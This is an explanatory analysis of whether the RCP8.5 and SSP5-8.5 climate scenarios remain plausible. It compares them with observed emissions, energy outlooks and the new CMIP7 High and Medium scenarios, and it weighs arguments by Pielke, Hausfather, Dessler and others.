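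**Climate policy.** Expected future policy affects the middle and bottom of the distribution of projected emissions more than the top. Liu and Raftery extend past trends, while the expert-based scenarios include policies that governments have not yet adopted. Both have similar 95th percentiles for CO2 emissions in 2100, but Liu and Raftery's median is almost twice as high. Liu and Raftery's 5th percentile is above 10 billion tonnes, while that of the expert-based scenarios is below zero, meaning the world removes more CO2 than it emits. The low chance of exceeding SSP5-8.5 therefore does not depend on assuming strong new policy.

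Forcing is much more likely to exceed 8.5 W/m2 than emissions are to exceed those in SSP5-8.5, because forcing also depends on natural carbon uptake and the build-up of methane, which are uncertain. The 8.5 W/m2 threshold is also slightly lower than the forcing in SSP5-8.5 itself, which reaches at least 8.7 W/m2. Sarofim and colleagues found that the chance of exceeding 8.5 W/m2 rises to about 7% by 2150, as emissions continue after 2100. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) describes another way to allow for the carbon cycle, which Huard and colleagues developed. Their method starts with a scenario's concentrations, calculates the emissions that would produce them in climate models, and then estimates how likely those emissions are.

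The smallest probabilities in the table are the least certain. A chance of 0.03% means only three of the 10,000 expert-based scenarios exceed the emissions in SSP5-8.5. Sarofim and colleagues advise some skepticism about such extremes, and a modest change in the experts' answers could easily raise the number from three to thirty, though the chance would still be only 0.3%.

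## What a gap does and does not show about plausibility

Emissions are well below RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, and in the main energy outlooks the gap keeps widening until 2050. Whether this makes the two scenarios implausible, as critics often conclude, depends on what they mean by "implausible."

### Four meanings of "implausible"

A scenario might be impossible, internally inconsistent, very unlikely, or just different from what most researchers expect. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

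| Claim about a scenario | Main evidence | Bearing of the emissions gap |
|---|---|---|
| It is impossible | Recoverable fuel and other physical limits | None |
| It contradicts itself | The scenario's own assumptions | None |
| It is very unlikely | Costs, long-run trends and probability models | Some |
| It is not the expected case | Emissions record, energy outlooks and current policies | Strong |

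The hardest claim to prove is that a high-emissions scenario is impossible. Even if the world has much less recoverable coal than RCP8.5 burns, natural gas could replace a lot of it. Emissions in the 2020s don't indicate how much fuel is left in the ground.

The best-known contradiction is in SSP5-8.5, where even today's poorest regions become very rich despite extreme warming. Matthew Burgess told Eos in 2020 that modellers had a good reason to leave out climate damage, because researchers can't measure the damage with a model that already assumes it. The contradiction would exist even if emissions had followed SSP5-8.5 exactly.

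In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the newer scenarios for CMIP7, the current round of coordinated climate-model experiments. They judge these scenarios plausible only on the assumption that climate change has no impacts, and they note that this matters most for the highest-emissions scenarios.

They use "plausible" to mean having a non-negligible likelihood, which they call a subjective judgement. They give no probabilities because the available methods rest on choices that researchers don't widely share, and they accept that the future could fall outside their range. A gap between a scenario and observed emissions is relevant to this kind of judgement only when combined with evidence about what drives emissions.

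The gap is strong evidence that RCP8.5 is not the expected case, but this is the weakest of the four claims, and the scenario's designers never disputed it. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, Pielke (2026) distinguishes likelihood from plausibility, judging coal use in the highest CMIP7 scenario extreme and unlikely but plausible.

### The growth needed to reach the end point

SSP5-8.5 emits about 126 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2100. This total includes land use, so the matching figure for 2025 is 42.8 billion tonnes. Getting from one to the other in 75 years requires average growth of

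100 × ln(126 / 42.8) / 75 = 1.4% a year

Starting from fossil CO2 alone, at 38.4 billion tonnes, would raise the growth rate to 1.6% a year. Fossil emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2018, so neither rate is extraordinary.

Most of the required growth is already in the scenario. The gap adds only

100 × ln(scenario now / observed now) / years left

and this amount shrinks as the target year moves further away. The table compares three targets, in percent a year from 2025.

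| Target | Growth in the scenario | Growth needed from actual emissions | Added by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 in 2050 (fossil CO2) | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| RCP8.5 in 2100 (fossil CO2) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| SSP5-8.5 in 2100 (total CO2) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

A shortfall that makes RCP8.5 hard to reach by 2050 makes little difference to the growth needed by 2100, so the gap alone does not rule out reaching the scenario's end point.

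However, percentages make the required growth look easier than it is. Emissions would have to rise by an average of 1.1 billion tonnes a year to reach 126 billion tonnes, compared with a rise of about 0.8 billion tonnes a year in fossil emissions during the boom of the 2000s.

Reaching the same annual emissions as SSP5-8.5 in 2100 would also not produce the same climate. With steady growth of 1.4% a year, the world would emit about 5,900 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, puts the SSP5-8.5 total for those years at roughly 7,600 billion tonnes, because emissions rise earlier in the scenario. At the conversion rate used earlier, the difference amounts to almost 1°C of warming. Matching the scenario's total would take growth of about 2.0% a year, which would bring annual emissions to around 190 billion tonnes in 2100.

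The stronger case against the end point rests on how fast the economy would have to grow to reach it. Emissions growth equals GDP growth minus the rate at which CO2 per dollar of GDP falls. If CO2 per dollar kept falling by 3.1% a year, as it has since the Paris Agreement, emissions growth of 1.4% a year would require the economy to grow by 4.5% a year until 2100, to about 30 times its present size. If CO2 per dollar fell by only 1.1% a year, as it did in the period before the agreement, GDP growth of 2.5% a year would be enough, which is less than the 3.1% recorded in 2025.

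Whether emissions can reach the scenario's end point therefore depends much more on how fast the economy decarbonises than on today's gap. Evidence on solar costs and coal demand suggests that the old, slow rate is unlikely to return for the rest of the century. That evidence would make SSP5-8.5 less plausible even if emissions were still on its path.

### Did the baseline fail as a prediction?

A no-policy baseline gives the emissions that would follow if governments adopted no climate policy and if population, the economy and technology developed as assumed. Governments did adopt climate policies, so emissions below the baseline do not refute it.

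But the baseline could still have been wrong, because it also relied on assumptions unrelated to climate policy. Up to 2017, emissions fell short of most baselines mainly because GDP per person grew more slowly than modellers expected, and that slower growth had little to do with climate policy. The EIA's 2011 Reference case also assumed existing laws as far as possible, yet its emissions for 2025 were only 2% too high, compared with 19% for RCP8.5. The EIA's errors may have cancelled out, since the world adopted policies that the projection left out. Even so, the comparison suggests that RCP8.5's emissions for the 2020s were too high even for a world without new policy.

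Researchers disagree about whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible for 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that emissions as high as in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", which implies that they once were plausible. Pielke traces the opposite view to the energy researcher Jesse Ausubel, who reviewed the first IPCC report in 1990. Ausubel objected that in its "business as usual" scenario, a long decline in CO2 per unit of energy stopped and even reversed. In 2026 he called that scenario and the 8.5 scenarios "lunatic". Hausfather and colleagues take a middle position, writing that a tripling of emissions by 2100 may never have been particularly plausible, even in 2011, but that a doubling was possible.

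Older probability estimates give some support to the claim that high-emissions scenarios have become less plausible. Sarofim and colleagues cite a study by Sokolov and colleagues, about 15 years old, with median warming of up to 5.1°C and a 95th percentile for forcing of about 11.6 W/m2. They conclude that the estimated chance of exceeding 8.5 W/m2 has dropped from more than 10% to less than 1%, mostly because researchers now project lower emissions.

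This shows that very high forcing looked plausible to some careful modellers at the time, but they could have been wrong. If most energy models made coal too cheap and plentiful, as Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argue, a probability of very high forcing calculated from such a model would have been too high.

### How much of the change is progress?

The dispute matters for anyone trying to estimate how much climate policy and clean technology have lowered expected warming. That requires comparing where the world is heading now with where it would have been heading without them, and nobody can observe the second path.

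Hausfather and colleagues measure progress from the baselines in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment database, which average about 3.5°C of warming in 2100. Subtracting the 2.8°C expected under current policies gives about 0.7°C of progress. Starting from RCP8.5 would give 1.7°C. They also cite two other estimates from before the Paris Agreement, 3.5°C from the IEA and 3.6°C from Climate Action Tracker, a project that assesses government policies. Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout report says* (2025) uses 4°C as the pre-Paris figure.

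| Assumed earlier course | Warming on that course | Warming now expected | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 4.5°C | 2.8°C | 1.7°C |
| Mongabay's pre-Paris figure | 4°C | 2.6°C | 1.4°C |
| Climate Action Tracker in 2015 | 3.6°C | 2.6°C | 1.0°C |
| Average Sixth Assessment baseline | 3.5°C | 2.8°C | 0.7°C |

The average baseline is easier to defend than RCP8.5, which was near the top of the range from the start, but it is still an average of whatever scenarios modelling teams submitted. Hausfather and colleagues point out that using this average probably understates progress slightly, because the database dates from 2022 and some of its baselines already include cheaper clean energy. An estimate of 0.7°C to 1.0°C for that progress seems reasonable, while 1.7°C seems too high.

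Even this range can't be divided neatly between policy and technology. Solar power became cheap partly because Bell Labs and the US government paid for early research, Germany and Japan subsidised installations in the 1990s and 2000s, and China then invested heavily in manufacturing. Without any of these decisions, solar panels would have been more expensive. But with these decisions in place, clean energy costs would probably have kept falling even without the Paris Agreement, so the agreement can't account for the whole reduction.

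### Why a 2050 outlook does not settle 2100

To draw conclusions about 2100 from an outlook that ends in 2050, an analyst has to assume that some trends continue, and that assumption can be badly wrong. Fossil emissions grew by 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2010, largely because of China's coal boom. Extending that rate from 2010 would have given 50 billion tonnes for 2025, 28% more than the 39.1 billion that the world emitted before subtracting the CO2 that cement absorbs. Hausfather and the energy researcher Justin Ritchie concluded in 2019 that the boom had not been typical of long-term energy trends.

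The recent slowdown could mislead analysts in the same way. UNN's *Global CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels reached a record 38.1 billion tons* reports that total CO2 emissions grew 0.3% a year over the last decade and 1.9% a year over the one before. If the slower rate continued from 2025 to 2100, emissions would reach about 54 billion tonnes a year, while the faster rate would take them to more than 175 billion. SSP5-8.5's 126 billion is between the two, so whether the extrapolation ends above or below the scenario depends almost entirely on which decade's rate the analyst uses.

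Longer trends should be more reliable. Pielke updated a test that Ausubel published in 1995, which tracks the carbon intensity of the world's energy from 1900. Carbon intensity has fallen by 0.40% a year on average, to 0.516 tonnes of carbon per kilowatt-year in 2024. At that rate, it would reach 0.370 in 2100. In CMIP7's highest scenario, High, carbon intensity is still 0.471 in 2100 because the decline stops after 2050. Pielke considers that assumption implausible on its face but would like to hear the justification.

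The result also depends on the choice of period. Pielke's values for 1900, 1990 and 2024 imply that carbon intensity fell by 0.40% a year before 1990 but only 0.21% a year afterwards. At the slower rate, carbon intensity would be about 0.44 in 2100, much closer to the High scenario's value, so the test is weak evidence against that scenario. The test is more informative about SSP5-8.5, because with carbon intensity falling at either rate, the world would need roughly three and a half to four times as much energy as today to emit 126 billion tonnes.

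Governments can also reverse their policies. Hausfather notes that climate policy has mostly strengthened over the past two decades, but weakened in the United States during both Trump administrations. The High scenario describes a wider reversal, in which governments roll back existing policies and renewable energy spreads much more slowly. Its CO2 emissions reach 55 billion tonnes in 2100, less than half the level in SSP5-8.5.

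A return to SSP5-8.5 would take more than a policy reversal, because some changes are hard to undo. If a government repeals a subsidy for solar panels, manufacturers will still know how to make them cheaply. A government can also keep cheap technology out with import barriers, or order coal plants to stay open, as the US government has done. Such measures slow the decline in emissions, but they would have to last for decades in most large economies to bring back a future dominated by coal. The other route would be a structural break that few models include, such as a cheap way to use coal that is too deep to mine.

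The outlooks narrow the range of possible emissions paths but can't show which one will occur. In the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, energy emissions are roughly flat until 2050. If total CO2 emissions also stayed at their 2025 level until then, reaching 126 billion tonnes by 2100 would require growth of 2.2% a year from 2050 to 2100. A 25-year delay would therefore raise the required growth rate much more than today's gap does.

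### Why lower emissions do not rule out high warming

Uncertainty in projected warming comes partly from emissions and partly from climate sensitivity, which is the warming that would eventually follow from a doubling of CO2 in the air. Hausfather runs the new scenarios through 841 versions of a simple climate model, FaIR, all of which fit past observations. Their median sensitivity is 3°C, with a 90% range of 2.0°C to 5.1°C.

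A third uncertainty is the carbon cycle. In a warmer world, oceans, forests and soils may absorb a smaller share of emissions, and thawing permafrost or dying forests could release carbon.

The table shows results for 2100. The Medium scenario keeps climate policies as they were in 2025, and its designers warn against treating it as the most likely future.

| Scenario | CO2 in 2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming | 90% range |
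|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP7 Medium | 34 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| CMIP7 High | 55 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 126 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |

Emissions in 2100 are nearly four times as high in SSP5-8.5 as in the Medium scenario, yet their warming ranges overlap between 3.5°C and 3.9°C. If the climate responds strongly to emissions, a world on current policies could warm as much as a world with SSP5-8.5 emissions and a weak response. The Medium scenario has about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100.

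### Is the worst case still open?

In August 2026, the US Global Change Research Program proposed amending the Fifth National Climate Assessment because it relied on RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5. The proposal describes the two scenarios as neither expected nor relevant to policy. Dessler (2026), in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, replies that the temperatures in these scenarios are plausible, even though the emissions may not be.

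The climate scientist Andrew Dessler ran the climate model FaIR with SSP2-4.5, a mid-range scenario, and with SSP5-8.5. All the runs were consistent with the warming observed so far. In 0.5% of the SSP2-4.5 runs, warming exceeded the median for SSP5-8.5, which Dessler puts at around 4°C. He therefore treats that temperature as a "plausible worst case" and argues that leaving it out would mean assuming the worst cannot happen.

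The argument correctly separates emissions from temperature, but 0.5% is only about four of the 841 runs, and whether that is non-negligible is a matter of judgement. The case is stronger for 4°C than for the full warming in SSP5-8.5. When Sarofim and colleagues included uncertainty in both emissions and the climate, their 90% range for 2100 was 1.7°C to 4.2°C, so the chance of exceeding 4°C was more than 5%. FaIR also leaves out carbon from thawing permafrost, which could make the true chance higher.

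In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) answers a similar claim, though not Dessler's. Pielke criticises a *New York Times* article in which Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote that worst-case warming remained "very much on the table". They estimated about a 25% chance that current policies would lead to more than 4°C of warming by 2150.

Pielke objects that this figure depends on what happens after 2100. The CMIP7 designers extended their scenarios to 2500 so that researchers could study slow processes such as ice sheet melt. The extensions follow simple rules and do not model energy systems or policies after 2100. The Medium scenario's extension adds about 1,300 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2100 and 2150. The High scenario, with its own extension, reaches about the same cumulative emissions by 2150 as RCP8.5 does by 2100. Pielke therefore argues that the article brought RCP8.5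 back by moving the end date from 2100 to 2150.

That is a good reason not to present the 25% as a forecast. It does not apply to Dessler's result, which is for the end of this century and uses no extension. Sarofim and colleagues estimate a 7% chance of exceeding 8.5 W/m2 by 2150 using separate emissions projections that run to 2300, so not all the evidence about 2150 comes from CMIP7. But any projection of society 125 years ahead is very uncertain.

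Authors can avoid much of this confusion by stating which year and quantity they mean. A gap in emissions is evidence mainly about the chance of exceeding SSP5-8.5's emissions. Sarofim and colleagues found that chance to be far smaller than the chance of exceeding 8.5 W/m2 or 4°C.

### When a very high scenario is a legitimate stress test

Kopp (2026), in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, agrees that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 are not central scenarios but argues that a scenario can matter for policy without being likely. Banks and flood engineers, for example, routinely test against events they do not expect.

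How improbable an outcome must be before it can be ignored depends on the decision. Sarofim and colleagues mention a recommended limit of one in a million per year for a large release of radioactivity from a nuclear plant, whereas few people carry an umbrella if the chance of rain is below 10%. They chose a threshold of 1% for climate analysis and acknowledge that others could choose differently. The chance that forcing reaches 8.5 W/m2 is below that threshold for 2100 but above it for 2150.

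The likelihood of the emissions hardly matters for some studies. For example, a researcher who wants to know how 3°C of warming would affect rainfall can examine rainfall in the years when an SSP5-8.5 run passes 3°C, then use a simpler model to estimate when, if ever, the world will get that warm. A very high scenario is useful here because more climate models reach 3°C or 4°C under it before their runs end. Economists use the same runs to estimate how damage increases with warming, since an estimate that stops at 3°C gives little information about 4°C.

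This approach has limits. Sea level depends on both the amount of warming and how long it lasts, so a brief period at 3°C in a fast-warming run is a poor substitute for a century at 3°C. Ocean acidification depends on CO2 itself, so it would be weaker if the same warming came from high climate sensitivity and lower emissions.

Researchers also need to separate the climate in SSP5-8.5 from the scenario's assumptions about society. Simulating the physical climate requires only gas concentrations and a few related inputs, but estimating heat deaths or crop losses also requires the population's size and wealth. SSP5-8.5 assumes a small, very wealthy population that can afford widespread air conditioning. Van Vuuren and colleagues intend researchers to combine climate simulations with many sets of assumptions about society, so a stress test can pair the warming from SSP5-8.5 with a poorer and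 more crowded world.

The scenario is still a poor reference for calculating the benefits of climate policy, and it can lead planners to spend too much on adaptation. For example, Sarofim and colleagues describe a town that builds its sea wall higher than the risk justifies, or abandons property unnecessarily. For decisions like these, they suggest that a scenario with forcing of 6 W/m2, which has a 25% chance of being exceeded in 2100, may be more suitable than one with 8.5 W/m2. The town could still check how the wall would perform under 8.5 W/m2, and perhaps build the foundations so that it can raise the wall later.

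## How the comparison was used in the 2026 climate scenarios

The IPCC questioned the high-emissions scenarios five years before climate modellers replaced them. In its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, it said the likelihood of scenarios such as RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 was "considered low" in light of recent developments in the energy sector. It cited Hausfather and Peters, who in 2020 had compared RCP8.5 with the IEA's projections. The IPCC still used SSP5-8.5 for the top of its warming range, partly because strong carbon-cycle feedbacks could produce similar concentrations from lower emissions.

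By 2021 it was also too late to replace SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that the last round took from 2015 to 2020 to get from emissions data to final climate-model runs. Some of the years it projected were over before the results came out. The comparison with observed emissions could change what the IPCC wrote about SSP5-8.5, but new scenarios had to wait for the next round, CMIP7.

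### Why the designers dropped emissions that high

The designers require every CMIP7 scenario to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. They say emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 no longer meet this requirement because of the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

Of these three reasons, recent emissions are the weakest when a scenario runs to 2100, because today's gap adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly growth that SSP5-8.5 needs. Cheap renewables are a stronger reason because they make the scenario's large growth in coal use less likely. Van Vuuren and colleagues list the three reasons in one sentence, citing only Hausfather and Peters, and do not explain how they weighed them. Pielke notes that the committee released no formal analysis of plausibility. The comparison therefore informed an expert judgement,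 not a calculated probability, and the designers leave estimates of likelihood to later research.

The designers also raised the bottom of the range, where the near-term comparison is much stronger evidence than it is at the top. In SSP1-1.9, the lowest of the previous scenarios, emissions fall rapidly from 2020. According to Hausfather, its net CO2 emissions from 2024 to 2100 total only about 110 billion tonnes, which the world now emits in less than three years. A few years of missed cuts can put such a scenario out of reach, whereas emissions that fall below a high scenario could still catch up over the following decades. The new Very Low scenario allows 310 billion tonnes, and its warming temporarily exceeds 1.5°C.

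Pielke (2026, *The Retreat Continues*) writes that the designers also found SSP3-7.0 implausible. The designers' sentence on high emissions names only SSP5-8.5, but their design implies much the same about SSP3-7.0. Emissions in SSP3-7.0 total about 5,140 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100, a third more than in the new High scenario, which is meant to be as high as is plausible.

### What High and Medium assume

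None of the seven new scenarios is a no-policy baseline. The High scenario starts from today's world and assumes that governments weaken or abandon their climate policies. Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest this could happen if voters opposed new wind farms or worried about jobs in fossil fuel industries, or if governments put national energy security first. They also suggest that the cost of renewables could stop falling if materials for solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became scarce or hard to trade.

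Modelling teams tested the High scenario with two sets of assumptions about society. One was SSP5, which also underlies SSP5-8.5. The other was SSP3, in which rival countries cooperate little and put up trade barriers. Emissions were similar, though often slightly higher with SSP5. The designers chose SSP3 because its societies would find it harder to adapt, which makes it more useful for studying impacts. The choice also avoids the contradiction in SSP5-8.5, which combines great wealth with extreme warming.

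Coal use is much lower in High than in its predecessors. Pielke reports that it reaches 247 exajoules (EJ) in 2100, 1.5 times the 2025 level, and that coal keeps roughly its present share of primary energy, 27%. If coal use rose steadily to that level, the world would burn around 15,000 EJ between 2025 and 2100. That is almost equal to the 2015 estimate of hard coal reserves, 15,300 EJ, and well under half of the coal burned this century in RCP8.5. According to Van Vuuren and colleagues, total fossil fuel use in High is still considerably more than known reserves, but considerably less than estimates of total resources.

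The Medium scenario keeps climate policy as it stood in 2025. It includes only policies that governments are officially implementing, so it leaves out national pledges under the Paris Agreement and net-zero targets with no policy behind them. Its emissions in 2030 are therefore higher than the pledges would allow. The modellers assume that each policy stays in place after its announced period ends and that governments add nothing new, but they allow technology to improve.

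### Final emissions beside SSP5-8.5 and the IEA scenarios

The design paper's charts use stylised curves, which the designers drew before the energy models had finished. Users of the data record, *ScenarioMIP-CMIP7 IAM quantification* (2026), were not allowed to publish analyses of the model results before 1 September 2026, so much of the early coverage relied on the stylised curves.

Pielke compared cumulative fossil CO2 emissions to 2100 in the draft and final scenarios. He found that High fell by 21%, from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes, and Medium by 18%, from 3,098 to 2,528 billion tonnes. At the conversion rate used earlier, the change in High would mean about 0.5°C less warming. But the published warming estimates fell only from about 3.4°C to 3.3°C, so other inputs, such as other gases or the version of the climate model, probably changed too.

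The table uses the final versions, in billion tonnes of CO2. The IEA scenarios come from the 2025 outlook, with 2 billion tonnes added for industrial processes.

| Scenario | 2050, with land use | 2050, fossil only | 2100, with land use | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 83 | ~80 | 126 | 4.6°C |
| CMIP7 High | ~48 | ~43 | 55 | 3.3°C |
| IEA Current Policies | – | 40 | – | 2.9°C |
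| CMIP7 Medium | ~37 | ~34 | 34 | 2.9°C |
| IEA Stated Policies | – | 32 | – | 2.5°C |

The 2050 values for High and Medium are estimates. Hausfather gives each scenario's emissions in 2100 and its total for 2024–2100 (3,820 billion tonnes for High and 2,814 billion for Medium). Each estimate comes from a smooth curve that runs from today's 42.8 billion tonnes to the 2100 value and matches the total. The same method gives 90 billion tonnes for SSP5-8.5 instead of the true 83 billion, so the estimates could be off by several billion tonnes. The fossil figures are total emissions minus average land-use emissions, which are the difference between Hausfather's totals and Pielke's.

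In 2050, emissions in High are only about 3 billion tonnes above those in the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, compared with about 40 billion for SSP5-8.5. Medium seems closer to the Stated Policies Scenario, even though Medium assumes no change in policy. This may be because the Current Policies Scenario assumes that new technologies spread slowly. Medium and the Current Policies Scenario nevertheless have the same warming in 2100, so differences in emissions after 2050, in other gases or in how the climate responds must offset the gap between them in 2050.

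Medium's warming is also slightly higher than some other estimates for current policies, such as the 2.7°C in Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

The details of these emissions figures could still change. IIASA, the research institute that hosts the scenario database, calls it a pre-release, and the modelling teams have submitted or are still preparing the papers that document it. The warming figures for the CMIP7 scenarios come from a simple climate model. Full climate models will now calculate CO2 concentrations from emissions where they can, so their results will include uncertainty about how much carbon forests, soils and oceans absorb.

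### Is High still too high?

The near-term comparison is strong evidence against SSP5-8.5 but gives little reason to reject High. Total CO2 emissions in High grow by an average of 0.3% a year from 2025 to 2100, about the same rate as over the past decade. Fossil emissions grow by 0.4% a year, less than half the rate since 2019, and reach about 53 billion tonnes in 2100. If they kept growing at the rate since 2019, they would reach about 75 billion tonnes.

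The energy outlooks don't exclude the High scenario either. Its fossil emissions in 2050 are less than 10% above those in the Current Policies Scenario, and a 25-year outlook could easily be wrong by that much.

Whether High passes Pielke's filter depends on the benchmark. With the Stated Policies Scenario, a scenario passes if its fossil emissions in 2050 are between about 28 and 36 billion tonnes, so High fails. With the Current Policies Scenario, the range is 35 to 46 billion tonnes, and High probably passes, at least with the wider tolerance. Pielke reports that no scenario with median warming above 3°C is plausible by this test, which would exclude High. But the headline median of 2.1°C comes from the stricter Stated Policies benchmark.

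The comparison ends in 2050, so passing it provides little evidence about a scenario's emissions for the rest of the century. Another new scenario, High-to-Low, has almost the same emissions as High until mid-century, but they then fall to slightly below zero by 2100. Comparing the two scenarios with any of the four outlooks would not distinguish them.

Pielke's main objection is that the carbon intensity of energy in the High scenario stops falling after 2050. It declines at its historical rate until then, reaching about 0.465 tonnes of carbon per kilowatt-year in 2050, but is slightly higher in 2100, at 0.471. Pielke compares this with the 1990 "business as usual" scenario that Ausubel had criticised.

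The carbon intensity assumption has a modest effect on emissions. If High kept the same energy use but its carbon intensity followed the long-term trend, its fossil emissions in 2100 would be about 42 billion tonnes instead of 53 billion. The paths separate only after 2050, so if the gap widened steadily, the cumulative difference would be nearly 300 billion tonnes, which corresponds to less than 0.2°C of warming. The difference would be smaller if carbon intensity followed its slower decline since 1990. Pielke has identified an assumption that needs a better justification, but correcting it would still leave High at around 3.1°C of warming.

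High may also be too low to cover every plausible future. Its emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2100 are well below the 95th percentile of about 73 billion in Liu and Raftery's projections, and the expert-based scenarios from Resources for the Future have a similar upper end. Both sets of projections therefore imply a more than 5% chance that emissions will exceed High's, though newer data may have lowered that chance.

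The designers keep High to explore what happens if climate policy largely fails. The scenario lets researchers study possible tipping points, extreme weather at high levels of warming and the limits of known adaptation measures. The designers expect High to be less likely than the middle scenarios, since a scenario at the edge of plausibility has to combine unusual assumptions. Hausfather defends exploring policy reversals because US climate policy has already weakened under Trump. In a blog post that Pielke quotes, Hausfather adds that governments can subsidise fossil fuels directly and put up barriers to clean energy.

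Pielke expects researchers and policymakers to focus on High because it is the most extreme scenario available, as they did with RCP8.5. The designers warn that High is neither business as usual nor a reference for the other scenarios. Pielke agrees but expects some readers to ignore the warning, and he proposes the range from Medium-to-Low to Medium as a reference instead. The lower end of that range would build a lot of future policy into the comparison, because in Medium-to-Low governments delay stronger action until 2040 and then reach net-zero CO2 by the end of the century. Medium alone is therefore a better benchmark for judging new policies.

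### Did the IPCC admit that its projections were wrong?

On 16 May 2026, US president Donald Trump wrote on social media that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its own RCP8.5 projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues write that the IPCC has published no such statement. The new scenarios come from researchers working under CMIP, part of the World Climate Research Programme. Van Vuuren told them that the designers treated the IPCC's input like any other review comment. The IPCC will assess the new scenarios, along with many others, in its next report.

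The timing in Trump's post is also wrong, because in 2021 the IPCC had already reported doubts about the likelihood of RCP8.5. The scenarios' designers presented their first ideas in two public webinars in September 2023, sent a draft to about 80 people later that year and opened another to general review in May 2024. The journal then held its own public review. Some newspapers nevertheless said that scientists had changed the scenarios "quietly".

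An executive order from May 2025 was closer to the published criticism. It said that RCP8.5 uses more coal than estimates of recoverable coal and that presenting the scenario as a likely outcome is misleading. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi had made the first point years earlier, and the scenario's designers agree with the second. But the order also calls RCP8.5 a worst-case scenario, and avoiding a worst case does not make it a failed forecast. RCP8.5's emissions for the 2020s were too high, which is a good reason to stop using it as a reference but does not show that climate models respond wrongly to a given amount of CO2.

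The distinction matters in practice because the US government wants to remove the highest scenarios from its Fifth National Climate Assessment. Dessler points out that this assessment provides the evidence for much of the federal government's climate planning.

Some commentary mistakenly treats new scenario results as forecasts. In the *New York Times* article that Pielke criticises, Wallace-Wells and Hausfather described a "new round of forecasts from the climate science community" as alarming. Pielke correctly objects that these are projections from Hausfather's own runs of a simple model, and that results from the full climate models are not yet available. But he also misreports the article as giving a 75% chance of 3°C of warming this century. The passage he quotes puts the chance at about 50% by 2100 and 75% by 2150.

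### Does the change show how much climate policy achieved?

The top of the scenario range has fallen from 4.6°C of warming in SSP5-8.5 to 3.3°C in High. Climate policy explains part of the difference. The climate scientist Chris Smith, one of the designers, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future" by bending the emissions curve. But the scenario was also unlikely from the start. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C between SSP5-8.5 and current policies to real progress.

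Comparing SSP5-8.5 with High is an even worse measure of what policy has achieved, because High assumes that governments undo much of it. The two scenarios also assume different things about how society develops, and their designers had different aims.

The numbers also don't support Pielke's claim that the range for current and pledged policies is now below what RCP4.5 was supposed to achieve with aggressive policy. Pielke's range, from the Medium-to-Low scenario to the Medium scenario, is about 4.1 to 5.7 W/m2. Only the lower end is below 4.5 W/m2, and it depends on policies that governments have not yet adopted.

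Removing a scenario from the set also does not change the warming that current policies would cause. Climate Action Tracker finds that climate action has essentially stalled for five years, and its estimate for current policies rose slightly in November 2026, from 2.6°C to 2.7°C. Even in the High scenario, the upper end of the 90% range is 4.4°C. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.
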